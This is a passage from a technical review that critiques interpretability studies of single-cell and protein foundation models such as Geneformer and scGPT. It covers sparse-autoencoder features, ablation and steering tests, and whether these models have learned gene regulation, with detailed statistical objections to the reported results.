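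The permutation test shuffled the labels within blocks defined by donor and tissue, so that differences between donors or tissues couldn't produce the match. The p-value was 0.0005, about what 2,000 shuffles would give if none of them matched as well as the real labels. The match is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but any data that distinguish the cell types would probably pass this test, including the raw counts.

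The lung panel failed on both trustworthiness and held-out branches. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that his requirements are strict enough to reject a panel with a strong overall correlation. The failure could also reflect a limit of the map, or the small lung panel may cover too little of the tree for a fair test, since immune cells in the lung are mostly mature. More panels from outside Tabula Sapiens would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

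The map is also more accurate along some branches than others. Groups on the erythroid branch lie in roughly the right order (a correlation of 0.768), but the order from monocyte to macrophage is close to random (0.082). His estimate that the manifold has eight to ten dimensions is rough too. A separate analysis gave the best result with eight, but the external score was still rising at ten, the largest number he lists for that test.

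### The ordering benchmark

Kendiukhov compared the program with established methods by computing pseudotime separately for each test donor and correlating it with each cell's developmental depth in the ontology. He mainly used a second version of the map, trained on 6,925 individual cells instead of averages. The table also includes balanced accuracy, which weights every stage equally, and AUC for distinguishing CD4 from CD8 T cells.

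| Method | Ordering, ignoring direction | Ordering, signed | Stage, balanced accuracy | CD4 or CD8, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map trained on cells | 0.439 | 0.249 | 0.552 | 0.867 |
| Map trained on averages | 0.235 | 0.093 | 0.465 | 0.803 |
| Palantir | 0.331 | −0.049 | 0.423 | 0.750 |
| Raw expression, 1,200 genes | 0.266 | −0.044 | 0.567 | 0.805 |
| Ten principal components | 0.259 | −0.007 | 0.503 | 0.842 |

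Kendiukhov's map has a headline score of 0.439, against 0.331 for Palantir, the best of the established methods. Both scores average the absolute value of the correlation, so a perfectly reversed order counts as perfect. Kendiukhov uses the absolute value because, he says, the direction of pseudotime is arbitrary when each donor is analysed separately. But a biologist needs to know which end contains the stem cells, and his map got the direction right for only 71% of the donor results. Its score falls to 0.249 when the correlations keep their sign.

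Taking absolute values also gives random orderings a score above zero. If a donor has ten equally common cell types and a method orders them at random, the average absolute correlation is about 0.27. Several of the baselines score close to that and have signed scores near zero, so they may be ordering the cells almost at random. The cell-trained map still scores highest on both measures, but its signed correlation of 0.249 is weak, and in a smaller test with four donors it was only 0.011.

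The larger problem is that the comparison favored the cell-trained map, whose loss includes the developmental distances and a term for classifying each cell's stage. Palantir, diffusion pseudotime and principal components use no stage labels. It isn't surprising that a method trained on the ontology agrees with it better. The map trained on averages, the one Kendiukhov originally discovered, has the lowest absolute ordering score of all ten methods he compared.

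His p-values also overstate the certainty. After correction, they are below 0.0000003 for every comparison. The abstract reports them alongside the absolute scores, but they are for the signed ones. He treats 88 splits of the data as separate results, though the same 15 test donors recur throughout. With one result per donor, the paired test he used couldn't give a p-value below 0.00006, even if the map did better for all 15. Kendiukhov acknowledges that reusing donors limits the independence of the splits.

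Raw expression classifies stages with the best balanced accuracy, slightly ahead of the map. The map is better at separating CD4 from CD8 T cells, and monocytes from macrophages (an AUC of 0.951, against 0.833 for raw expression). Ten principal components come close to the map on both tasks, with 0.842 for the T cells and 0.944 for monocytes and macrophages, so much of the map's advantage over raw expression may come from reducing 1,200 numbers to ten.

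### What does scGPT contribute?

Every step from gene expression to the ten-number map is linear. The program multiplies x by fixed matrices, subtracts a constant and multiplies by W. This is equivalent to multiplying x by a single matrix with 1,200 rows and ten columns, then subtracting a constant. (Kendiukhov gives this form for the map trained on averages, and the cell-trained one presumably shares it.)

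Anyone could train such a matrix directly on raw expression, with the same loss and the same developmental distances. In the version of the program that uses one scGPT matrix, the two approaches can produce the same set of maps if that matrix is invertible. scGPT would then affect only which of these maps training tends to produce. That could still be useful, because a good starting representation helps when there are only 298 training groups. To measure scGPT's contribution, Kendiukhov would have to train the same small map on raw expression, on principal components, and on matrices from a copy of scGPT with random weights.

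He reports none of these controls. He didn't train a ten-dimensional map on developmental distances for his raw-expression and principal-component baselines. The closest comparison is a small neural network he trained on raw expression separately for each task. It was better than the extracted map at classifying stages (0.499 against 0.468) and worse at separating CD4 from CD8 T cells (0.828 against 0.856). The map's advantage on T cells may come from its extra training on labelled stages rather than from scGPT.

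The same problem affects his comparison with scGPT's own embeddings. A three-layer network trained on those embeddings did significantly worse than the extracted map on six of eight measures, and Kendiukhov emphasises that the map needs about a thousand times fewer trainable parameters. But he counts only the final classifier's 5 to 170 parameters and leaves out the thousands of weights in W. The network trained on the embeddings also never received the developmental distances.

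A simple baseline nearly matched the preprint's second map, which concerns communication between cells. Kendiukhov compared the map with two principal components, which at first did better on external data. He revised the training several times, testing each version on external data, until the map reached a correlation of 0.983, 0.006 higher than the baseline's. He didn't train on the external data, but choosing a version after repeated tests on it still favours a lucky result. In an early control, randomly chosen pairs of molecules did at least as well as the real signalling pairs in 37% of draws.

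### One attention head and four gene programmes

Kendiukhov trained a separate map for each of scGPT's 96 attention-head matrices and scored it on the large external panel. The head he selected, in layer 2, gave a correlation of 0.634 with developmental distance after he removed the effects of donor and tissue. The three pooled versions scored between 0.605 and 0.632. Replacing the pooled matrices with the selected head's matrix reduced the program from 17.5 to 5.9 megabytes without a significant loss on any of eight classification measures.

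His results suggest that the signal is spread across scGPT, although he calls it "surprisingly localized". The five best heads are in layers 0, 2 and 6, and all scored between 0.610 and 0.636. If heads from different parts of the model work equally well, the inputs they share, including the gene expression data and the supplied tree, may matter more than any one head. He also chose the head by its score on the external panel, so that panel no longer gives an independent estimate of the head's performance.

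To see what the matrix does, he approximated it as a sum of 64 factors:

xA ≈ Σ (x · uᵢ) vᵢ

Factor i adds up the activity of the input genes, weighted by uᵢ, then multiplies that sum by the weights in vᵢ to get its contribution to each gene's output. For instance, a factor might add up the activity of genes typical of monocytes, then raise the output for a related set of genes. This factored version is only 0.73 megabytes but performs significantly worse than the full matrix on five of the eight measures.

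Kendiukhov then removed one factor at a time and measured how much classification suffered. Four factors accounted for 66.2% of the total damage. He named them by comparing their genes with known markers:

- f01 responds to monocyte and macrophage genes and matters most for identifying a cell's branch.
- f02 contrasts B cells with T cells and natural killer cells. Its genes include IL7R, which is active in many T cells, and HLA-DRA, which is active in B cells.
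- f00 contrasts granulocytes with T cells and natural killer cells, and matters most for identifying a cell's stage.
- f03 separates monocytes and macrophages from granulocytes. It reads LYZ, the gene for the antibacterial enzyme lysozyme.

These labels are plausible, and they make the program easier to inspect than most neural networks. But the four factors don't work well without the other 60. Removing those lowered balanced accuracy from 0.820 to 0.572 for branches and from 0.435 to 0.191 for stages. The four factors also depend on one another. With f01, f02 and f00 but not f03, the AUC for distinguishing monocytes from macrophages was 0.381, worse than guessing.

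The removal test shows what the extracted program uses, which may differ from what scGPT uses to predict gene expression. The contrasts are among the largest differences between immune cells, so a similar factorisation of a co-expression table might find them too.

Kendiukhov also moved groups of stem cells across the map towards other cell types. All the groups moved in the myeloid direction, towards granulocytes and monocytes, ended up among myeloid cells, and 73% of those moved in the erythroid direction ended up among erythroid cells. This confirms that the map has a consistent layout, but the map was trained to have that layout. The experiment also changed only positions on the map and nothing inside scGPT.

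No independent group appears to have published a replication as of October 2026. Kendiukhov's follow-up paper, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), describes experiments on steering cell development in another model, Geneformer, but they use a different method and don't test the map in scGPT. Anyone replicating the original study would first have to establish how he computed the 1,200 × 1,200 matrices.

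## Do the models use the features that are found?

A probe or an SAE can find a property that the model never uses, because later layers depend on an embedding x only through certain weighted sums, r·x. If v is a feature's direction and r·v is zero for all of these sums, removing the feature doesn't affect the later layers. Unused features are likely, because the residual stream keeps whatever a layer adds until another layer cancels it. In an earlier study that Kendiukhov describes in his atlas of Geneformer and scGPT features, he switched off attention heads that seemed to record which genes regulate which, and the model's behaviour didn't change.

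Researchers have two ways to test whether a model uses a feature. Ablation sets the feature's activation z to zero, which turns x into x − zv. Steering sets it to a chosen value a, which gives x + (a − z)v. In both cases, researchers then run the remaining layers and compare the output with that of an unaltered run. Ablation shows whether the model relies on the feature for an ordinary input, while steering shows whether it responds to the feature, sometimes at strengths that never occur in real data.

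If changing a feature changes the model's output, that is direct evidence that the feature affects the model. It does not show that the feature does so in the way its label implies, or that living cells would respond as the model does.

### The specificity ratio

Kendiukhov tested whether features act as their labels imply on 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 of Geneformer. He zeroed each one in 200 cells, measured how the model's output scores changed, and compared the genes that match the feature's label with all the others:

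specificity ratio = |mean change at matching genes| / |mean change at other genes|

A ratio of 1 means that removing the feature affected both groups equally. The median was 2.36. Thirty of the 50 features had a ratio above 2, six were above 10 and two were above 100. Four of them show what the ratio measures:

| Label of the feature | Change at matching genes | Change at other genes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
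| Negative regulation of cell differentiation | −0.208 | +0.002 | 114.5 |
| Disposal of misfolded proteins | −0.129 | −0.001 | 108.1 |
| Mitotic spindle (F4516) | +0.672 | +0.063 | 10.6 |
| Mitotic spindle (F1023) | −2.799 | −0.367 | 7.6 |

The two highest ratios come from tiny denominators rather than large effects. F1023 changes its matching genes 13 times as much as the top feature does, yet its ratio is far lower. The denominator can be near zero even when the other genes change, because the formula averages the signed changes first. If half of the other genes rose by 0.2 and half fell by 0.2, their mean change would be zero and the ratio infinite. Averaging the absolute changes would keep these changes from canceling out.

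The ratio also doesn't distinguish increases from decreases. Removing F1023 lowers the scores of mitotic spindle genes and removing F4516 raises them, but both features count as specific to the spindle.

Kendiukhov also reports that the average change at matching genes, −0.116, is 23 times the average at other genes, −0.005. F1023 alone accounts for nearly half of the average at matching genes, and the average at other genes is so small partly because increases for some features cancel decreases for others. The median is a better summary, although it describes features he chose for their rich annotation.

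### How much of the effect is built in?

The test is partly circular because Kendiukhov labels each feature from its top 20 genes, so the genes that match the label include some of those that activate the feature. Zeroing a feature changes the vectors of the genes on which it is active, and it can affect other genes only through attention in layers 12 to 17.

For example, a cell might have 2,000 genes, 50 of them in one pathway, and a feature might be active on 20 genes, five of them in the pathway. If zeroing the feature lowers the score by 1 at those 20 genes and has no effect elsewhere, the mean change is 5/50 = 0.1 in the pathway and 15/1,950 = 0.0077 outside it. The ratio is 13, although the scores of the other 45 genes in the pathway didn't change.

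However, the output at the active genes could have stayed the same if later layers didn't use the feature's direction. A clear effect at these genes is therefore good evidence that Geneformer uses the feature, but weak evidence that the label is correct. Kendiukhov could test the label by leaving out every gene on which the feature is active and checking whether the rest of the pathway still changes more than other genes with similar expression.

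He ran the same test on 50 features in layer 7 of scGPT. The median ratio was 0.98 and none exceeded 2. He blames the input, because he hadn't saved the cells' expression values and gave every gene a value of 1.0. This is plausible, since the input showed which genes were present but not how active they were, so many features may not have responded normally. Repeating the test with the real values would show whether he is right. For now, the test gives no evidence that scGPT's features are specific.

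### Tracing effects from feature to feature

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, which Kendiukhov published in *Bioinformatics* in June 2026, measures how removing one feature changes other features. He zeroed a feature in one layer and recorded the activations of all the features in later layers, usually in 200 cells. For each pair of features, he calculated

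d = mean change / standard deviation of the change across cells.

Kendiukhov counted a pair as connected if d was above 0.5 or below −0.5 and more than 70% of cells changed in the same direction as the mean. He traced 120 features in the main Geneformer run and 90 in each of three others, which varied the cells, the SAE's training data or the model. This gave 96,892 connections. Between 65.5% and 89.4% of them were negative, so removing a feature usually weakened later ones. He calls this "inhibitory dominance", which is confusing because the earlier feature supports the later one in these cases.

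In this study, a connection between two features is "biologically coherent" if they share at least one label from five databases. Depending on the run, 50.9–68.5% of connections between labelled features were coherent, compared with 8.5–23.4% when the labels were shuffled among the features of each layer. But the starting features had been chosen for their good annotation, and a feature with many labels is more likely to share one. With 20 starting features drawn at random from the annotated ones, the rate fell to 21.5% in one draw and 26.3% in another, still about 2.5 to 3 times the 8.5% expected by chance.

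The remaining excess, like the "information highways" in his atlas, may come from features in different layers that respond to the same genes. For example, removing an early feature that is active on CDK1 changes that gene's vector, which in turn changes later features active on CDK1. Those later features probably share the cell-division label. This can happen without one process in the model influencing another. Consistent with this, 91–95% of the features affected by an ablation also tended to be active alongside the removed one. Counting only the changes at genes where the removed feature was inactive would distinguish the effect of shared genes from the influence of one process on another.

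Kendiukhov argues that his graph doesn't merely restate co-expression, because co-expression between the features' main genes explains less than 1% of the variation in connection strength. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he included only pairs of features that had already passed the threshold and scored each pair by the highest correlation among many pairs of genes, which leaves less variation to explain.

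The SAE's own errors are also a problem. He replaces the original embedding with an altered reconstruction, so the comparison run needs to use a reconstruction too. He writes that it does and that the errors cancel, but his list of steps describes an ordinary run. He also writes that the SAE explains over 95% of the variance, but the figure in his atlas is 77–85% for Geneformer. Passing the embedding through the SAE without zeroing anything would show how many connections come from these errors.

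Geneformer and scGPT connect 1,142 of the same ordered pairs of biological processes, about ten times as many as expected by chance. But for pairs of genes that appear in both graphs, the effect strengths have a correlation of only 0.10. The signs of the effects match for 66.3% of these pairs, but around 60% would match by chance because most effects in both models are negative.

### Every active feature in one layer

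In a follow-up preprint, Kendiukhov removed each of 4,065 features in layer 5 of Geneformer and measured the effects in three later layers. He found 1,393,850 connections, and only eight features had none. Eight of the 20 most connected features had no label. He sensibly treats this as a warning against studying only labelled features, but 46% of all the features he tested had no label, so the most connected ones are not unusual in this respect.

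The number of connections is less reliable than in the earlier study because he used only 20 cells per feature but kept the same threshold for d. Random variation would produce a d of 0.5 about 4% of the time with 20 cells, but almost never with 200. He tested roughly 56 million pairs, so if the changes varied randomly between cells, about 2 million could pass the threshold by chance, before the rule about consistent direction removed some. Chance can't easily explain the whole pattern, since the next layer had 694,646 connections and the last only 255,823, but it may account for much of the count for some features.

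He also removed features two or three at a time and concluded that Geneformer is highly redundant. The combined effect was 0.74 of the sum of the separate effects for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. If he measured these effects by d, as he did in the rest of his tracing work, the way d is calculated may explain the shortfall. When two independent changes have the same mean and standard deviation, removing both features doubles the mean but multiplies the standard deviation by √2. The combined d is then √2 times a single d, or 0.71 of the sum. For three features, the figure is 0.58. Both figures are close to his results, yet the calculation assumes no redundancy. A triplet that mixed features for DNA damage and cell division gave 0.56, which also suggests that the shortfall has little to do with shared pathways. Repeating the analysis with mean changes instead of d would show whether any redundancy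 remains.

### Steering proteins and cells

Simon and Zou avoided circularity in a steering test by measuring the effect at a different residue from the one they changed. Some features in the small ESM-2 are active on glycines that recur at every third position, as they do in collagen. They took a short sequence with a glycine and, three positions later, a hidden residue. They raised the activation of one of these features on the glycine alone and added the SAE's reconstruction error back, so that nothing else changed. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position too, and the effect extended to further repeats but grew weaker.

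Three features that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only where the researchers raised them. This control makes the result convincing because it shows that the spacing matters, not just the amino acid. But the result concerns three features and a very simple pattern, and Simon and Zou write that more complex concepts remain difficult to steer, partly because success is hard to measure.

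Schuster took feature 2306 in multiDGD, her candidate for red blood cell development, raised it to its maximum, and compared the model's predicted gene expression before and after. In cells that were already becoming red blood cells, the affected genes were linked to oxygen transport and red cell development. In natural killer cells, they were linked to both oxygen transport and killing other cells, and in T cells, to chemokine and calcium signalling. The feature's effect depends on the cell type, so a single label can't fully describe it.

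The shift in stem cells is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schuster had chosen the feature partly for the size of that shift. The change in output is also unsurprising, because multiDGD generates its predictions from the 20 numbers she altered. Her study appeared in the proceedings of a 2025 meeting on machine learning in computational biology.

*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* describes similar experiments on AIDO.Cell. Raising and lowering a feature for defence against viruses changed gene expression in opposite directions, in line with the label. The opposite changes alone aren't informative, because small steps either way along almost any direction have roughly opposite effects. The researchers also found combinations of features that moved CD4 T cells towards CD8 T cells. Useful comparisons would be adding the difference between the two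 cell types' average embeddings, which might have the same effect, and raising random features by the same amount. The workshop abstract gives no effect sizes.

In one experiment in Kendiukhov's follow-up, features affected the model but mostly not as their labels implied. He took 14 Geneformer features that are more active in mature immune cells, multiplied their activations by up to five in immature cells, and measured whether the output became more similar to that of mature cells. If the features drove maturation, all 14 should have made the output more similar, but nine made it less similar on average. The three features in the last layer moved every cell's output towards that of mature cells, while all four in layer 11 moved it away on average.

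From this, he concludes that Geneformer's layers encode the direction of development. A simpler reading is that the last layer feeds almost directly into the output, so adding more of what distinguishes mature cells makes the output look more mature. A feature from an early layer, amplified to five times its normal strength, passes through many later layers that were never trained on such an input. The shifts were also tiny, at most 0.003 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. Testing other last-layer features would show whether the effect is specific to those associated with maturity.

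### Removing technical effects

Steering could also have a practical use in removing differences between laboratories from a model's output. The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports that changing features in scGPT and scFoundation can reduce unwanted technical effects while preserving the main biological signal.

This should work well if technical and biological signals have separate features. It is risky if one feature combines them, like the imagined feature for "T cell in study A", because setting that feature to zero would remove some of the cell's identity along with the batch effect. A good test would check whether cells from different laboratories become more similar while rare cell types and known differences between patients remain distinct.

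The preprint calls the features "causally related" to model behaviour, while the 2026 workshop version calls them "functionally related" and doesn't explain the change. Altering a feature and observing the output is a causal test of the model, so the new wording doesn't necessarily weaken the claim. "Functionally" may be less likely to suggest that the features cause anything in cells. The workshop version also drops the statement that features often fail to unify cell types, but keeps the claim about reducing technical effects.

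### What would happen in a living cell?

None of these steering experiments changed a living cell. Feature 2306 exists only in the SAE, so nobody can raise it in a stem cell. To test the model's prediction, a biologist would have to choose genes associated with the feature, change their activity in real cells and compare the result with the prediction. Even a feature that reliably changes the predicted expression of haemoglobin might fail this test if the model has learned only co-expression.

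*Causal Circuit Tracing* distinguishes causes inside the model from causes in cells. When Kendiukhov compared the effects in his graph with real gene knockdowns, the direction of change agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

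## Have cell models learned which genes control which?

One gene controls another if changing the first gene's activity changes the second's. For transcription factors, *Mapping the transcriptional regulatory network of a fungal pathogen* uses a stricter standard, counting a gene as a direct target only if the factor binds the gene's promoter and thereby affects its expression. Two genes can be co-expressed without either controlling the other if a third gene controls both.

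### Three genes, two explanations

Gene A might code for a transcription factor that switches on genes B and C, or B might switch on A, which then switches on C.

| Arrangement | Correlation of A and B | Correlation of A and C | Correlation of B and C | Effect of lowering B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A switches on B and C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | None on A or C |
| B switches on A, and A switches on C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | A and C both fall |

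If the effects are linear and the noise is normally distributed, undisturbed cells look the same in both cases, no matter how many a laboratory sequences. A model trained to predict hidden genes would do equally well whichever arrangement it assumed, but lowering B distinguishes the two.

Other kinds of data can also help. *Dissecting cell identity via network inference and in silico gene perturbation* (Kamimoto, Stringa and colleagues, 2023) presents CellOracle, which infers regulatory networks from gene expression combined with other single-cell measurements. It then simulates changes to transcription factors using only data from undisturbed cells. The researchers tested it on blood development and zebrafish embryos. Geneformer, by contrast, receives only RNA counts.

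### The knockdown test

CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) lowers the activity of one chosen gene. A short guide RNA brings a disabled form of the DNA-cutting protein Cas9 to the start of the gene, where the protein keeps the gene from being copied into RNA. In the screens that Kendiukhov used, this typically reduced the gene's RNA to about 35% of its normal level.

He took the known targets from *TRRUST*. Han, Shim and colleagues (2015) built the first version by searching about 20 million abstracts for sentences on gene regulation and curating the results by hand. It listed 8,015 interactions for 748 transcription factors, or about 11 per factor.

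For his atlas of features, Kendiukhov chose 100 genes from a CRISPRi screen of K562 leukaemia cells, 48 of them transcription factors in TRRUST. He ran 20 cells with each knockdown through Geneformer and calculated the activations of the layer 11 features. He compared these with activations at 100,000 gene positions from control cells, and counted a feature as responding if the difference was significant, with an effect size above 0.5. For each transcription factor, he tested whether the top genes of the responding features overlapped with the factor's TRRUST targets.

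Of the 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature, about 2.5 on average. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) changed a feature that matched their known targets, below his goal of 30%. He concludes that Geneformer detects that a cell has changed but doesn't represent which targets should change.

The SAE had learned its features from K562 cells alone, so he repeated the test with his SAEs trained on mixed tissues. The number of matching factors was 0 in layer 0, 4 in layer 5, 5 in layer 11 and 1 in layer 17. The five in layer 11 were ATF5, BRCA1, GATA1, RBMX and NFRKB. None of the three factors from the original test (MAX, PHB2 and SRF) matched in that layer.

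Chance could explain both results. If none of the 48 factors had a real match and each had a 5% chance of passing, two or three would pass on average, and five or more would pass about 9% of the time. Random sets of three and five factors drawn from the 48 would share no members 71% of the time. GATA1 is the most plausible match, because it controls the development of red blood cells and K562 comes from a related lineage, but it did not pass the original test.

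### Is Geneformer the limit?

Kendiukhov argues from the small improvement that the limit is Geneformer, not the SAE or its training data. But the repeat changed only the SAE's training data. It kept the same knockdown cells, number of cells, target list, dictionary size and thresholds, any of which could have hidden a real signal.

The effect threshold is a particular concern because it could explain why so few of the 4,608 features responded. Kendiukhov doesn't define the effect, but suppose it is the change in average activation across all gene positions, measured in standard deviations. Suppose also that a feature has the same strength wherever it is active. An average feature is active at only 0.7% of positions, so turning it off completely would lower its average by just 0.08 standard deviations. A feature would have to be active at 20% of positions or more to pass the threshold by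 turning off, which is much too broad for one factor's targets.

Twenty cells are also very few for detecting changes in individual genes. Suppose a target gene averages one counted RNA molecule per cell, and the knockdown lowers this to 0.7. The expected total across 20 cells falls from 20 to 14, but chance would typically shift a total of 20 by four or five. The same problem affects the 92 knockdowns that changed a feature, because 20 cells may differ from the controls by chance, for instance if more of them are dividing. Kendiukhov could have measured how often this happens by testing groups of 20 control cells in the same way.

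The target list is also incomplete, as he acknowledges. Suppose a factor controls 500 genes and TRRUST lists a random 11 of them. A feature whose top 20 genes were all true targets would still usually fail the test. It would need at least two listed targets for a p-value below 0.05 against a background of 2,000 genes, but it would have none about 64% of the time and two or more only about 7% of the time.

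The choice of cells may also have put Geneformer at a disadvantage. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's training data excluded cancer cells and immortalised cell lines because mutations may change what genes do. K562 is an immortalised cancer cell line, so even if Geneformer had learned how a factor works in healthy blood cells, this might not apply to K562.

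Kendiukhov also used only one dictionary size. In layer 11, the original SAE leaves about 18% of the variance unexplained, and that 18% could contain information about regulation. A linear probe on the full embeddings would avoid this problem.

A higher score wouldn't have settled the question either, because Geneformer received the RNA counts of the knockdown cells, in which the targets had already changed. A feature for a group of co-expressed genes could respond to that change even if Geneformer hadn't learned which factor controls them. To test for regulatory knowledge, researchers should change only the factor in the input and check whether the model's representation of its targets changes.

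### What a positive control would look like

A positive control applies the same test where the signal is known to be present. The simplest one would use the genes that changed most in the raw counts of the same 20 cells, without Geneformer. If those genes matched TRRUST for only a few of the 48 factors, a low score for Geneformer's features would be unsurprising.

Researchers could also add an artificial signal to the embeddings, using a direction that is active only on one factor's known targets. They would weaken it by a realistic amount in the knockdown cells and train a new SAE. Repeating this with different numbers of cells and incomplete target lists would show how strong a signal has to be for the test to detect it.

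In a separate study of attention weights, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov compared attention with simple correlation and with GENIE3 and GRNBoost2, two programs designed to infer regulatory networks. In brain tissue, all scored between 0.52 and 0.53 against curated target lists, where 0.5 is chance. Because the specialised programs also scored near chance, this benchmark can't show that foundation models are unusually poor at identifying regulation.

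### Attention against simple baselines

The attention study includes 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests on Geneformer and scGPT. Its main question is whether the attention between two genes predicts if lowering one's expression with CRISPRi will change the other's. For each of 280 knockdowns in K562 cells, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by their attention score with the target gene, then calculated the AUC for distinguishing the genes that changed from those that didn't.

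| Ranking | K562 cells | RPE1 cells (retina) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in Geneformer | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the other gene alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |

The variance baseline gives the same ranking for every knockdown, so it contains no information about which gene controls which. It still does best, probably because some genes respond to many kinds of disturbance and because changes are easier to detect in highly expressed genes. In RPE1 cells, attention does clearly better than correlation, but Kendiukhov says this is because attention reflects the same general properties of genes.

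He tested this by combining three of these properties (variance, average expression and how often the gene has a zero count) in one classifier. It scored 0.895 in K562 and 0.942 in RPE1. Adding attention changed these scores by −0.0004 and +0.0001. The K562 result was similar when he analysed transcription factors separately from other genes.

This is stronger evidence than the SAE test because it uses far more knockdowns and doesn't depend on TRRUST. It shows that these attention scores add almost nothing to predictions of which genes will change. But most of those changes may be indirect, and Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control. One possible control would be to give the same classifier data on where each factor binds DNA. If that data didn't improve the predictions either, we could conclude little about attention from the result.

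He also compared attention with TRRUST directly. In K562 cells, gene pairs listed in TRRUST tended to have higher attention than other pairs, with an AUC of 0.66. However, a shuffled list that kept each gene's number of partners still gave an AUC of 0.63, so most of the signal seems to come from some genes having more listed partners than others.

The study's experiments on switching off attention heads are less convincing. Kendiukhov measured the effect on the same AUC, and the baseline of 0.704 equals the score for attention in layer 13. If he read the attention from that layer, removing later parts of Geneformer couldn't have changed the score. Removing every head in layer 14 did leave the score exactly at baseline, as did removing the small networks in layers 13 to 15. Removing the heads he ranked as most regulatory may have made little difference for the same reason, since the late layers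 matched TRRUST best.

### Evidence for regulatory knowledge

Chen and colleagues, who developed Geneformer, deleted only the transcription factor GATA4, a gene linked to congenital heart disease, from the ranked gene lists of heart muscle cells grown from stem cells. They then measured how far the embeddings of other genes moved. The embeddings of direct targets, identified by where the GATA4 protein binds DNA, moved more than those of indirect targets or the housekeeping genes that most cells use (p = 0.000033).

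This is better evidence that a model has learned regulation than its response to cells that have already changed. But GATA4's direct targets may also be the genes most strongly co-expressed with it in heart muscle, and a model that had learned only co-expression would then give the same result. A stricter test would compare these targets with genes that are equally co-expressed with GATA4 but not bound by it, and repeat the comparison for many transcription factors.

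Chen and colleagues also report that the largest Geneformer, without fine-tuning, distinguished targets of NOTCH1 from other genes better than standard methods trained for the task. The comparison gave a p-value of 0.049, but with only three runs per method, an exact version of the test can't give a p-value below 0.1. NOTCH1 targets may also share functions, which could let a model identify them without having learned that NOTCH1 controls them.

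In an interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Christina Theodoris, who led Geneformer's development, describes how simulated deletions with the model pointed to a transcription factor not previously known to matter in heart muscle cells. Experiments confirmed that the cells need this factor to contract with normal force. This shows that Geneformer can identify an important transcription factor, but not that it represents which genes the factor controls.

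Kendiukhov's later paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, also provides some evidence. He derived pairs of factors and targets from the connections between features. The pairs matched TRRUST only 1.12 times as often as expected by chance, but they matched a large set of DNA-binding data 2.06 times as often as expected by chance. That set has about 8,300 targets per factor, so it is far less likely than TRRUST to miss a real target. However, the background included 22,076 genes, many of which are probably inactive in K562. Active genes have open promoters where many factors bind, so almost any list of active genes would show some enrichment. Restricting the background to genes that K562 expresses would show how much of the enrichment remains.

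The same study compared directions of change with those in real knockdowns. Across all pairs in K562, they agreed only 0.03 percentage points more often than expected. For pairs with evidence of direct binding, the excess was 0.89 points, which Kendiukhov presents as a weak but detectable signal. But with only 3,545 such pairs, the standard error is about 0.84 points even if the pairs are independent. The excess in RPE1 was 1.03 points, with a standard error of about 0.7, so neither excess is clearly different from zero.

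*Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model* (2026) describes a fairer way to measure attention. It ranks the genes within a cell by their attention from a factor, then compares the factor's targets with matched background genes. If the genes are matched on average expression and variance, this removes much of the advantage that simple baselines get from those properties. But the model's prompts are about a factor's targets, so if its training included lists of known targets, high attention to them could simply reproduce those lists.

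### Models trained on perturbations

Kendiukhov suggests that models need to train on perturbation data to learn regulation, and some developers already do this. In *TxPert predicting cellular responses to unseen genetic perturbations*, Valence Labs claims that its own model's predictions for genes it hasn't seen perturbed are often nearly as accurate as repeating the experiment. It also claims that, for new pairs of genes, TxPert does better than adding up their separate effects. But *The Landscape of Single-Cell Foundation Models*, an August 2026 review preprint by Jiang, Fang and colleagues, still describes perturbation modelling as a challenge for cell models.

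Even accurate predictions wouldn't prove that a model represents direct regulation, because it could make them by learning which groups of genes respond together to similar perturbations. But it would be useful to try Kendiukhov's method on a model that has predicted unseen knockdowns well in independent tests. If that model's SAE features also failed to match known targets, the method would probably be too weak to support his conclusion about Geneformer.

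## Could simpler methods, or an untrained model, give the same result?

In Kendiukhov's test of attention, ranking genes by their variance predicted the effects of knockdowns better than Geneformer's attention did, and computing a variance takes no neural network. Claims about SAE features need similar comparisons, each of which tests a different alternative explanation:

| Comparison | What follows if it does as well as the features |
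|---|---|
| Raw counts or sequences | The pattern was already in the input |
| Principal components of the embedding | Finding it didn't require a sparse dictionary |
| The embedding's own coordinates | The embedding was readable without an SAE |
| A linear probe | Labelled examples were enough to find the concept |
| A model with random weights | Training the model didn't produce the feature |

Researchers should also train the SAE a second time. A feature that doesn't reappear may depend more on the run than on the model.

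For cell models, the closest comparison on raw counts is probably non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard way to find groups of genes that vary together. It represents each cell's counts as a sum of gene programmes with non-negative weights, which is nearly the form of an SAE's reconstruction. If these programmes matched as many Gene Ontology terms as Geneformer's features do, the features' matches would be weak evidence of what Geneformer had learned.

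Comparing features with single coordinates is more common, but it can underestimate the coordinates. Simon and Zou rescaled each ESM-2 coordinate to run from 0 to 1, then applied the same thresholds as for features. A coordinate that takes both positive and negative values is usually near the middle of this range, so the two lowest thresholds, 0 and 0.15, count it as "on" almost everywhere. A coordinate that drops sharply at zinc fingers would also score badly, because only high values count. Testing each coordinate in both directions would probably narrow the gap between 15 and 143 matched concepts, but is unlikely to close it.

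### A simulation with known causes

Schuster tested SAEs on simulated gene counts whose hidden variables she knew. Each of 100,000 cells starts with an activity for each of 100 gene programmes. A batch effect shifts these activities, and the cell's type switches off about 70% of the programmes. The count for each of 20,000 genes depends on the sum of the final activities of about ten programmes. She trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, to represent each cell with 150 numbers, and trained SAEs on those numbers.

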